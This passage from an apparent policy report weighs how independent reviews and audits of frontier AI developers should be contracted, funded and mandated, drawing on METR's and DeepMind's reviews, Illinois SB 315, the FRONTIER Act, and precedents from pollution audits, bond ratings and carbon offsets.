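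Redaction rules need precise wording. In the OpenAI investigation, the company could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting redactions to information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Charnock and colleagues favour similar limits and would forbid a developer to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But "commercially sensitive" is so broad that Anthropic could probably have used it to justify most of its November redactions.

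The last choice is who hears about serious problems. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving all findings to a named senior employee responsible for responding. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would eventually add a government body for exceptional cases, but expect this to be difficult while assessments are voluntary. Escalation also depends on how long the review lasts, because reviewers may not know whether the developer fixed anything after they leave.

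The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly promised to host embedded reviewers. These promises are not legally binding, so either company could narrow the terms or end the arrangement.

### Terms to agree before paying

Before the work starts, a funder can still walk away if the developer refuses its terms. The contract should include at least these:

- The developer states in writing the exact claim, the system and setting it covers, and the decision that depends on it. The DeepMind reviewers spent part of their three months working this out for themselves.
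- Reviewers receive the full text and the evidence behind it, and choose which employees to interview. They can publish a list of the requests that the developer refused.
- The developer has no veto. It may redact only for reasons listed in the contract and within a fixed time, such as three weeks. Reviewers mark each redaction and say whether it affects their conclusions, and an independent person who can see the material settles disputes.
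- Reviewers publish their assessment of the case as they first received it, as well as any updated version.
- The developer replies in writing within a month and says what it will change.
- A named senior employee receives serious findings immediately, and the board receives any that remain unresolved.
- Reviewers get the same pay whatever they conclude. If the developer withdraws access, they keep their pay and may publish what they have found so far.
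- Reviewers disclose jobs, investments and close relationships that might influence them, and wait a year before working for the developer or its competitors.
- The developer promises not to sue reviewers for work within the agreed scope.

Publishing the first assessment matters because a successful review can otherwise look pointless. If a developer fixes every fault before publication, readers see only a sound case and a reviewer with no complaints. METR published both versions of its March and May reviews and told readers to rely on the originals.

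The veto is harder to judge from the record. Anthropic could have blocked METR's reviews in March and May 2026. It could also have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter METR review in October based only on the company's internal report. It blocked none of them, but published reviews cannot show how often developers use a veto, because blocked reviews are never published. In March and May, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never came out. A funder who cannot get rid of a veto should at least insist that reviewers be allowed to announce the review while it is under way.

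Developers can accept better terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the four companies had the right to approve the report. METR cautioned that the project was still not designed to provide robust accountability. Charnock and colleagues note that the report left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

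### What a review costs

A funder can estimate the cost of a review from the number of people and weeks reported in published reviews. The table uses two rates for reviewers' time, $75 an hour ($12,000 for a 160-hour month) and METR's top salary of $503,000 a year (about $42,000 a month).

| Review | Person-months | Cost at $75 an hour | Cost at METR's top salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind safety case, one round | 4 | $48,000 | $168,000 |
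| METR's acceleration assessment | 6.3 | $76,000 | $264,000 |
| A continuous team of the same size, for one year | 30 | $360,000 | $1.26 million |

Reviewers' time is only part of the cost of a review. A realistic budget for one confidential safety case might allow four person-months for the first round and two more to check the developer's revisions. At $25,000 per person-month, that comes to $150,000. Management and offices would add half as much again, or $75,000, lawyers $25,000 and computing $50,000, for a total of $300,000.

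Computing could cost much more. Reviewers in the OpenAI investigation used AI to help them get through roughly 1,300 transcripts of AI agents at work and 1.2 million message board entries. Charnock and colleagues put the cost of that model use at about $400,000. Developers often supply model use free, as Anthropic did for METR, but this makes reviewers more dependent on the developer. The developer's staff time is a further cost, which the funder would not normally pay.

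### Harsh findings, shared circles and late reviews

Reviewers may fear that a harsh report will lose them their access. METR's experience is mildly reassuring. Its May review was the most critical of the first three, and by August its staff were working inside Anthropic. But METR had accepted Anthropic's main conclusion every time, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had judged a model too dangerous to release. The DeepMind reviewers had no access to lose, but they worried that public criticism would discourage developers from publishing safety cases, so they tried to keep their criticism constructive.

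The contract can protect reviewers' pay and their right to publish, but it can't oblige a developer to invite them back. A funder can give the team several years of work across different developers, so that being turned away by one doesn't close it down. The funder can also make it public when a developer refuses a team it previously accepted.

METR may have agreed with Anthropic's conclusions because Anthropic was right, or because the two share an outlook. People who review frontier AI often know the people who build it, and some used to work with them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues argue that excluding everyone with such connections would be impractical because so few people have the expertise.

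The DeepMind review suggests a partial remedy. Its team included specialists in conventional safety engineering, who were used to asking how a company controls changes to a critical system. That background probably led them to software accidents such as Knight Capital. METR's reviewers, whose job is testing language models, paid closer attention to whether a model could recognise that it was being tested. A funder can put both kinds of expertise on one team, or commission two teams and compare their findings.

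Most of the reviews so far came too late to influence a release. The DeepMind review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the company published its model card (a summary of a model's abilities and tests) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR's May review excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, because the report under review did not cover it. Reviewing late also made METR's job easier, because it had evidence that nobody has when deciding whether to release a model. METR (2026) acknowledged in its March summary that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

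A full review may not fit into the weeks before a release, but part of it can. The DeepMind reviewers found some of their most basic objections very early, such as the missing description of the system. They said that with closer contact, they could have sent the case back then and asked for what was missing. A funder could pay about $25,000 for two people to spend two weeks checking a draft for gaps of this kind before the developer sets a release date. The full team would start once the developer had filled the gaps.

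## Requiring audits by law

A developer can turn down any offer of outside review, even a free one. An audit mandate removes that choice by requiring the developer, by law or contract, to let an outside body check it.

A mandate creates demand for audits, because every developer it covers has to buy one and cannot wait for someone else to pay. It can also compel access to records that no grant could buy. But it does not train auditors or give them any particular reason to be thorough. Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million, a superficial one costs $100,000, and the regulator accepts either. A developer that only needs a signed report saves $900,000 by choosing the superficial audit, and probably avoids some embarrassment. This is a serious risk under the rules below, since most of them let the developer choose its auditor.

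### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who is covered | What outsiders check | What becomes public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The model, by testing it | At most a summary | In force, but signing is voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance with the act and with the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report | Law, with audits from 2028 |
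| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Whether the developer's precautions are adequate | Summary and redacted report | Bill in committee |
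| Connecticut pilot | Companies that seek certification | Compliance with state AI and privacy laws | An evaluation of the pilot | Law |
| California SB 813 | Developers that chose to take part | Compliance with an accredited private body's standards | Nothing | Failed in 2026 |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a set of commitments developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chapter's central duty, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

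The duty has two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It can also go ahead without evaluators if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, but a developer that offers poor pay or unattractive terms is more likely to qualify for it. Developers can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

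Illinois is the first American state to require audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. From January 2028, each must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with these and related duties.

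Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify its redactions. State officials receive the redacted version too, so they may be no better able than the public to judge whether the redactions hide anything important.

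Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July. California and New York already had laws on safety frameworks and transparency, but neither requires an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), which could mean that the audits are workable or that OpenAI does not expect them to be very demanding.

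The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but would give the auditor an explicit right to question staff and examine systems. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including those for models used only inside the company.

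At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The government could see the full report and overrule excessive redactions. A funder would want many similar terms in a contract for a voluntary review.

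LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Connecticut is starting smaller, with a pilot in which its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs and a research institute will evaluate the results. These details come from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of an earlier bill, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) places the pilot in Public Act 26-100. The verifiers check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, which is very different from checking a safety case. Certification would help a company in court but wouldn't protect it completely,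 according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

California's SB 813 would have offered a bigger reward, a shield against lawsuits for harm, to developers that met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed this session, but AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. Unlike a mandate, such a scheme lets developers opt out if they do not want the reward.

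### Following a policy and being right

Suppose the developer in the invented hacking case writes a framework promising to run a two-day trial with sixty amateurs before each release, and to release the model unless the group using it does clearly better. It runs the trial, sees no clear difference and releases the model. A compliance auditor could examine every record and correctly report that the developer kept its promise. The trial would still be too short and small to support the claim that the model does not help amateurs.

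The legal texts send outsiders to answer different questions about such a case:

| Question | Rule that requires an outsider to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the developer run the trial it promised? | Illinois SB 315, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit |
| What happens when somebody else tests the model? | EU Code of Practice |
| Is a two-day trial an adequate precaution? | The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers |

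None of the rules requires an outsider to assess whether the argument in a developer's published safety case holds. An IVO would come closest, since it could hardly judge the precautions adequate without considering the reasoning behind them.

Under the Illinois act, an auditor could also ask whether a published safety argument is misleading, because the section that auditors check compliance with forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Even a literally true statement could count as misleading, such as Anthropic's in August 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its research. But the ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely believed in its two-day trial would probably not be breaking it.

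Compliance audits can also discourage ambitious promises. An auditor has to report a deviation if a developer promises a two-month trial and runs it for only six weeks, but a competitor that promises two days and delivers them gets a clean report. Illinois limits this a little by requiring developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their frameworks, so they cannot quietly lower their standards before an audit.

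The FRONTIER Act's test of adequacy has a different weakness. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. A verifier who compared only expected values could approve it if its benefits were worth $11 billion. Most people would not call that model safe, and the people who benefit might not be the ones who bear the risk. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical standards to the verifiers, because standards written into law would soon be out of date. This flexibility is useful, but it means the law's strictness would depend heavily on the rules for licensing verifiers.

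### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far an audit relied on the developer's word. The third column of the table gives an invented example, using the claim that the developer kept its hacking filters on for every customer.

| Level | What the auditor does | What they might still take on trust | Possible now? |
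|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The developer's statement that every customer gets the filtered version | Yes |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | That the logs the developer handed over are complete | Yes, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, across more of the company's systems and processes | That nobody has tampered with the systems that produce the logs | No |
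| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Very little that could change the conclusion | No |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. METR's work inside Anthropic since then has probably gone beyond AAL-1 in some respects. The two highest levels still need research, for example into how to analyse information too sensitive for an auditor to read directly.

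An assurance level measures confidence in a finding, not safety. An auditor might establish at AAL-4 that a developer fully complied with a useless policy. An expert with no inside access might still correctly identify a fatal gap in a published argument, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case may have done with the premise about stealth. A regulator therefore has to specify both the question an audit should answer and the level of assurance. Illinois requires broad access to documents, which would support something like AAL-2, but the audits it requires mostly address the narrower question of compliance.

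### What earlier audit laws achieved

New York City has the closest precedent for these laws. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have each tool independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign.

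In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Each employer largely decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer that posts nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

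Weak enforcement made this worse. The city agency responsible relied mainly on complaints, though applicants seldom know which software rejected them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Fines start at $500, and the law does not require employers to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit.

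The new AI laws avoid part of this problem. Illinois uses revenue and computing power to define which developers are covered, which leaves less room for interpretation than "substantially assists". From 2027 the covered developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, so officials should know whose audit reports to expect. But Illinois gives developers much of the same discretion over what they promise in their frameworks that New York gave employers over whether its law applied to them.

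The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a harder job, closer to that of an IVO. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Part of the auditor's job is to judge whether the company has properly assessed and reduced risks, such as those to elections and public health. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the company has to respond to any recommendations.

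There is no agreed measure of how well a platform protects elections. Under the European Commission's rules for these audits, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject them, but has few accepted alternatives. An IVO judging whether a developer had done enough about scheming would be in a similar position, and might end up using the developer's own tests.

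Platforms published the first of these audits in late 2024, so there is little evidence about their effects. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to data. But the Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier, before X's first audit, so the case shows that regulators can act without audits but not what audits add.

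Neither precedent is a close match. New York's law covers thousands of employers, any of which could skip an audit for years without being noticed, and its fines are trivial. The AI laws concern perhaps a dozen companies, which journalists and rivals watch closely enough to notice a missing audit. A superficial audit would be much harder to notice, and the European experience is probably the better guide to that risk.

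### Unwilling firms, box-ticking and scarce auditors

The best argument for a mandate is that it covers developers who would never volunteer for an audit and stops those who do volunteer from backing out. It also places the same burden on careful and careless developers.

The strength of an audit requirement depends on the penalty for ignoring it. Illinois allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If a thorough audit costs $1 million, a developer might save no money by obeying the first time, though breaking the law would also risk bad publicity. The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a separate violation, so a developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe $30 million.

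Mandates should also make reports easier to compare. Illinois requires every auditor to cover the same items, including the method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, so a customer could see that one auditor interviewed staff and another only read documents. The verdicts are harder to compare, because "substantially complied" means little unless the reader knows how demanding each developer's framework is.

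Opponents reply that audits required by law turn into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, name this as one of the main dangers. They propose a non-profit body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. They also want companies and philanthropists to pay for independent studies of audit quality. Such studies would be a good use of a funder's money once the Illinois reports start to appear.

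Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. This gives IVOs a strong reason to look hard for problems and record what they find. But the bill also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since a single judgment could bankrupt them. Yet protection this broad leaves the threat of losing the licence as nearly the only pressure on IVOs to be thorough, and a government with only two or three verifiers will hesitate to shut one down.

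The shortage of auditors is less of an obstacle to compliance audits than to judgements of adequacy. If ten developers each needed a yearly audit that took four people three months, the total would be 120 person-months, or ten people working full-time, and conventional auditors could do much of the record-checking. Continuous verification at five very large developers, with ten verifiers each, would need 50 people, twice METR's technical staff, and most of them would have to understand how AI systems fail.

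A mandate could itself attract people to the work, because annual audits would provide steadier employment than a series of grants. Illinois has given prospective auditors until 2028 to prepare. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO would begin at least a year after the government licensed one with capacity to take on clients, and the Government Accountability Office would report on the market every year. These delays are sensible, but the federal duty would never begin if no qualified organisation applied for a licence.

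A yearly audit may also be too slow for systems that change within weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings, like the claims they test, expire when their assumptions no longer hold. An Illinois report could be accurate when the auditor signs it but describe a superseded model by the time the public reads it. Its findings on matters that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, would stay accurate longer.

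The cost to small companies is the easiest objection to answer, at least for now. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest developer that Illinois covers 0.2% of its yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act could cover a company with only $17 million in yearly revenue, and the same audit would cost that company 6% of its revenue. But the Act would cover it only if it also spent an average of $333 million a year on AI, so it could presumably afford the audit. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the spending threshold as a way to spare smaller innovators unnecessary paperwork.

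High thresholds can exempt small companies that build dangerous models, which becomes easier to do as training gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act would let officials use regulation to raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them.

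## Deciding who pays the reviewer

Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors, which is how auditing works in most industries. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, rewards reviewers for being lenient, even when they don't intend to be.

Suppose a firm earns $300,000 a year from reviewing one developer. If it has a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a favourable report and a 60% chance after a harsh one, a harsh report costs it $90,000 in expected fees. Few reviewers would lie for that, but the risk of losing a client makes it easier to drop a doubt near the end of a review than to spend another week investigating it. Brundage and colleagues warn that this kind of bias can be unconscious, and that auditing can turn into "rubber stamping", as they say it did in finance before the 2008 crisis.

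A developer could get lenient reviews even if every reviewer resisted the pressure. Suppose ten honest firms differ in how much evidence they demand, and four of them would accept the invented hacking case with its two-day trial. A developer that talks to all ten before signing a contract can pick one of the four. Over time, the strict firms lose business to the lenient ones.

### Four powers over a reviewer

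A developer can influence a review by choosing the reviewer, paying them, controlling their access or approving what they publish. These powers often go together, but they can be separated.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | The law requires access | Developer must publish, but can redact |
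| METR's reviews of Anthropic, March and May 2026 | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | METR and four companies, by agreement | METR's donors | The companies | METR, but the companies approved any use of non-public evidence |

Donors fund METR, so developers don't control its pay, but a developer that dislikes METR's conclusions can still decline to invite it back. Illinois requires developers to give auditors access but still lets them control the auditors' income. A funder who can't remove all four of the developer's powers at once needs to know which do the most damage.

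### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

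The court that created the system tried to keep auditors honest. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

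The experiment covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
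- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old rules, so the researchers could measure how much auditors there were hiding. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of factories just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention, but only 19% belonged there.

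Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the difference at 28%. Its size depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. The difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they had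 good reason to think those readings were real.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The likely reason is that the regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power and water in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. A truthful review of an AI system would likewise change little if nobody penalised the developer for the problems it found.

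### Which part of the reform worked

The four changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show what paying auditors from a pool would have achieved on its own. The researchers thought they had too few factories to test each change separately, and doubted that some would work alone. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, an auditor paid from a pool would still want to be known as lenient.

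Higher pay alone was probably not enough to make auditors honest. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above what factories normally paid, but taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, so an auditor who stopped fabricating would, on average, have been slightly worse off. The random checks and the risk of losing the work presumably supplied the rest of the incentive.

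Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell steadily during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Reported pollution did not jump this way under the old rules. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so auditors may have been reacting to something else that changed at the start of the year.

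Two of the changes would be hard to copy in AI. A pollution reading has a right answer, and another laboratory can take it again ten days later. But two competent reviewers might disagree about whether a two-day hacking trial is long enough, and the second opinion isn't necessarily right. If a funder paid reviewers for agreeing with a second team, the reviewers might just learn to guess what that team would say.

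The experiment also tested only some of the four powers. The law already required factories to let auditors in, and the regulator received the reports under both sets of rules. Auditors who worked from a central pool but needed each factory's permission to enter might have been much less candid.

Gujarat's later policy suggests what governments will accept. According to J-PAL, since 2015 the state's software has assigned auditors at random and factories have paid a fixed price, so factories still bear the cost but can't choose their auditor or haggle over the fee. India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random allocation, according to a summary by TaxTMI, an Indian tax and law site. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees so that no auditor takes money directly from the company it audits. If the price is truly fixed and the assignment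 truly random, it matters less whether the money comes from the factory or from a pool. It would matter again if the factory could delay payment after a harsh report, which a pool cheaply prevents.

### When bond issuers began to pay

A change in the credit rating business comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

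Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category, and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain why the gap closed, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

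The rise also occurred only where one would expect leniency to be profitable, in bonds likely to bring S&P larger fees and bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average rise saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

This is good evidence that the payer affects the verdict, but it is one decision by one company, and S&P could have changed something else at the same time. It also doesn't fully separate the effect of paying from the effect of choosing the rater, because a company that pays for its rating can threaten not to buy the next one. The rise doesn't prove that the new ratings were less accurate, since the old ones could have been too harsh.

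Investors have biases of their own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which credit ratings favoured the position of the investor paying for them. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the rating. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a reviewer may not become impartial as soon as the developer stops paying.

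### Auditors of carbon credits

Carbon offsets are a more recent and more disputed case. A project developer, such as one protecting a forest, earns credits for the emissions it claims to prevent and sells those credits to companies that want to offset their own emissions. Before a registry issues the credits, the developer chooses and pays an auditor to check the claim.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Cynthia Giles, a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency, published a study of audits of carbon offset projects in *Science* in July 2025. They concluded that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they inspect cannot vouch for a project's credibility, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). The climate news outlet Drilled reports that 305 audits by 21 auditors failed to catch projects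 that claimed too many credits. Staff at Verra, the registry that issued the credits, had reviewed the audits and also missed the problem.

Verra's main objection is fair. The researchers chose the study's 95 projects because they already knew that these projects had overstated their credits. Verra points out in *Beyond the Headlines* that it had 2,485 registered projects, so the study covered just under 4% of them. Because the study includes only failed audits, it cannot show how often audits fail in general. It also has no comparison group of auditors paid by someone else. A trade body for the auditors rejected the findings too, according to Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025).

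Even so, the carbon market is relevant to AI because its audits, like reviews of safety cases, involve many judgements. Giles told Mongabay, an environmental news site, that she had counted over 100 judgements by the auditors in a single audit. A slight bias in each could add up to a large error without anyone noticing a decision to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, mostly had to read instruments.

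Verra, the registry, is supposed to check the auditors, but it charges fees according to the number of credits a project registers, so it earns more when the auditors approve more credits. Putting a third party between the developer and the auditor helps only if the third party does not profit from a favourable report.

Verra defended having auditees pay by saying that the party seeking certification normally pays, and asked, "Who else would?" Gujarat's present system is a partial answer, because it shows that a company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee.

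### Six sources of money and their biases

Brundage and colleagues say that philanthropy and payments from developers now provide most of the money for assessing AI. They list alternatives, including insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and large business customers, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. Every funding source has a bias, though some biases are easier to correct.

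| Source of money | Likely bias | Useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Lenient reviews and narrow questions | Somebody else chooses the reviewer, at a fixed fee |
| Philanthropists | Too much attention to the risks that donors already care about | Several donors with different views, and long grants |
| Government institutes | National priorities, such as security or attracting AI companies | A budget fixed for years, and freedom to publish |
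| Industry levy | Whatever suits the people who allocate it | A board that developers do not control |
| Insurers | Neglect of losses that their policies do not cover | High compulsory cover, and publication of findings |
| Large customers | Neglect of harm to outsiders, and loyalty to products they already use | Customers pool money and do not pick the reviewer |

Philanthropic funding most directly avoids the bias that comes from being paid by the developer, but it can make a reviewer dependent on its donors. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, lists a $22.7 million gift from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 on its *Support us* page. An organisation with one donor that large has reason to worry about what the donor thinks. A reviewer whose donors believe AI is extremely dangerous may also find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than after a reassuring one.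 This would bias reviews in the opposite direction from auditee-pays, and would be just as damaging to a funder who wants to know whether an argument is sound.

Governments have steadier budgets and can eventually compel access. Brundage and colleagues observe that national institutes often specialise in risks that match their countries' priorities and security expertise. A government that has asked a developer to build data centres, or bought its products for the army, also has some reason to prefer a review that attracts little attention. Philanthropists can pay for work on some of the risks that governments neglect.

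Large customers resemble the investors who used to pay for ratings. A bank that has spent $50 million building services on a model would rather hear that the model is safe, while a bank still negotiating the price might welcome a few published faults. If twenty customers with different interests contributed to a pool, these biases would partly cancel out, but the customers would still share a lack of interest in harm to anyone else.

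### Making insurers pay

An AI Frontiers essay, reposted by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers hired by developers. It argues that verifiers whom developers choose and pay would have a financial incentive that could conflict with high standards. An insurer would risk its own money if it wrongly judged a developer to be safe. Supporters of private verification argue that competition would push verifiers to set better technical standards than a government could write.

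Insurers have more reason than auditors to be strict, because an insurer has to pay the claims when something goes wrong, while an auditor keeps its fee. Brundage and colleagues also think insurers would be natural employers of auditors, because they profit from measuring risk accurately. Developers could still shop around for a cheap policy, but an insurer that won their business by ignoring risks would expect to lose money on it.

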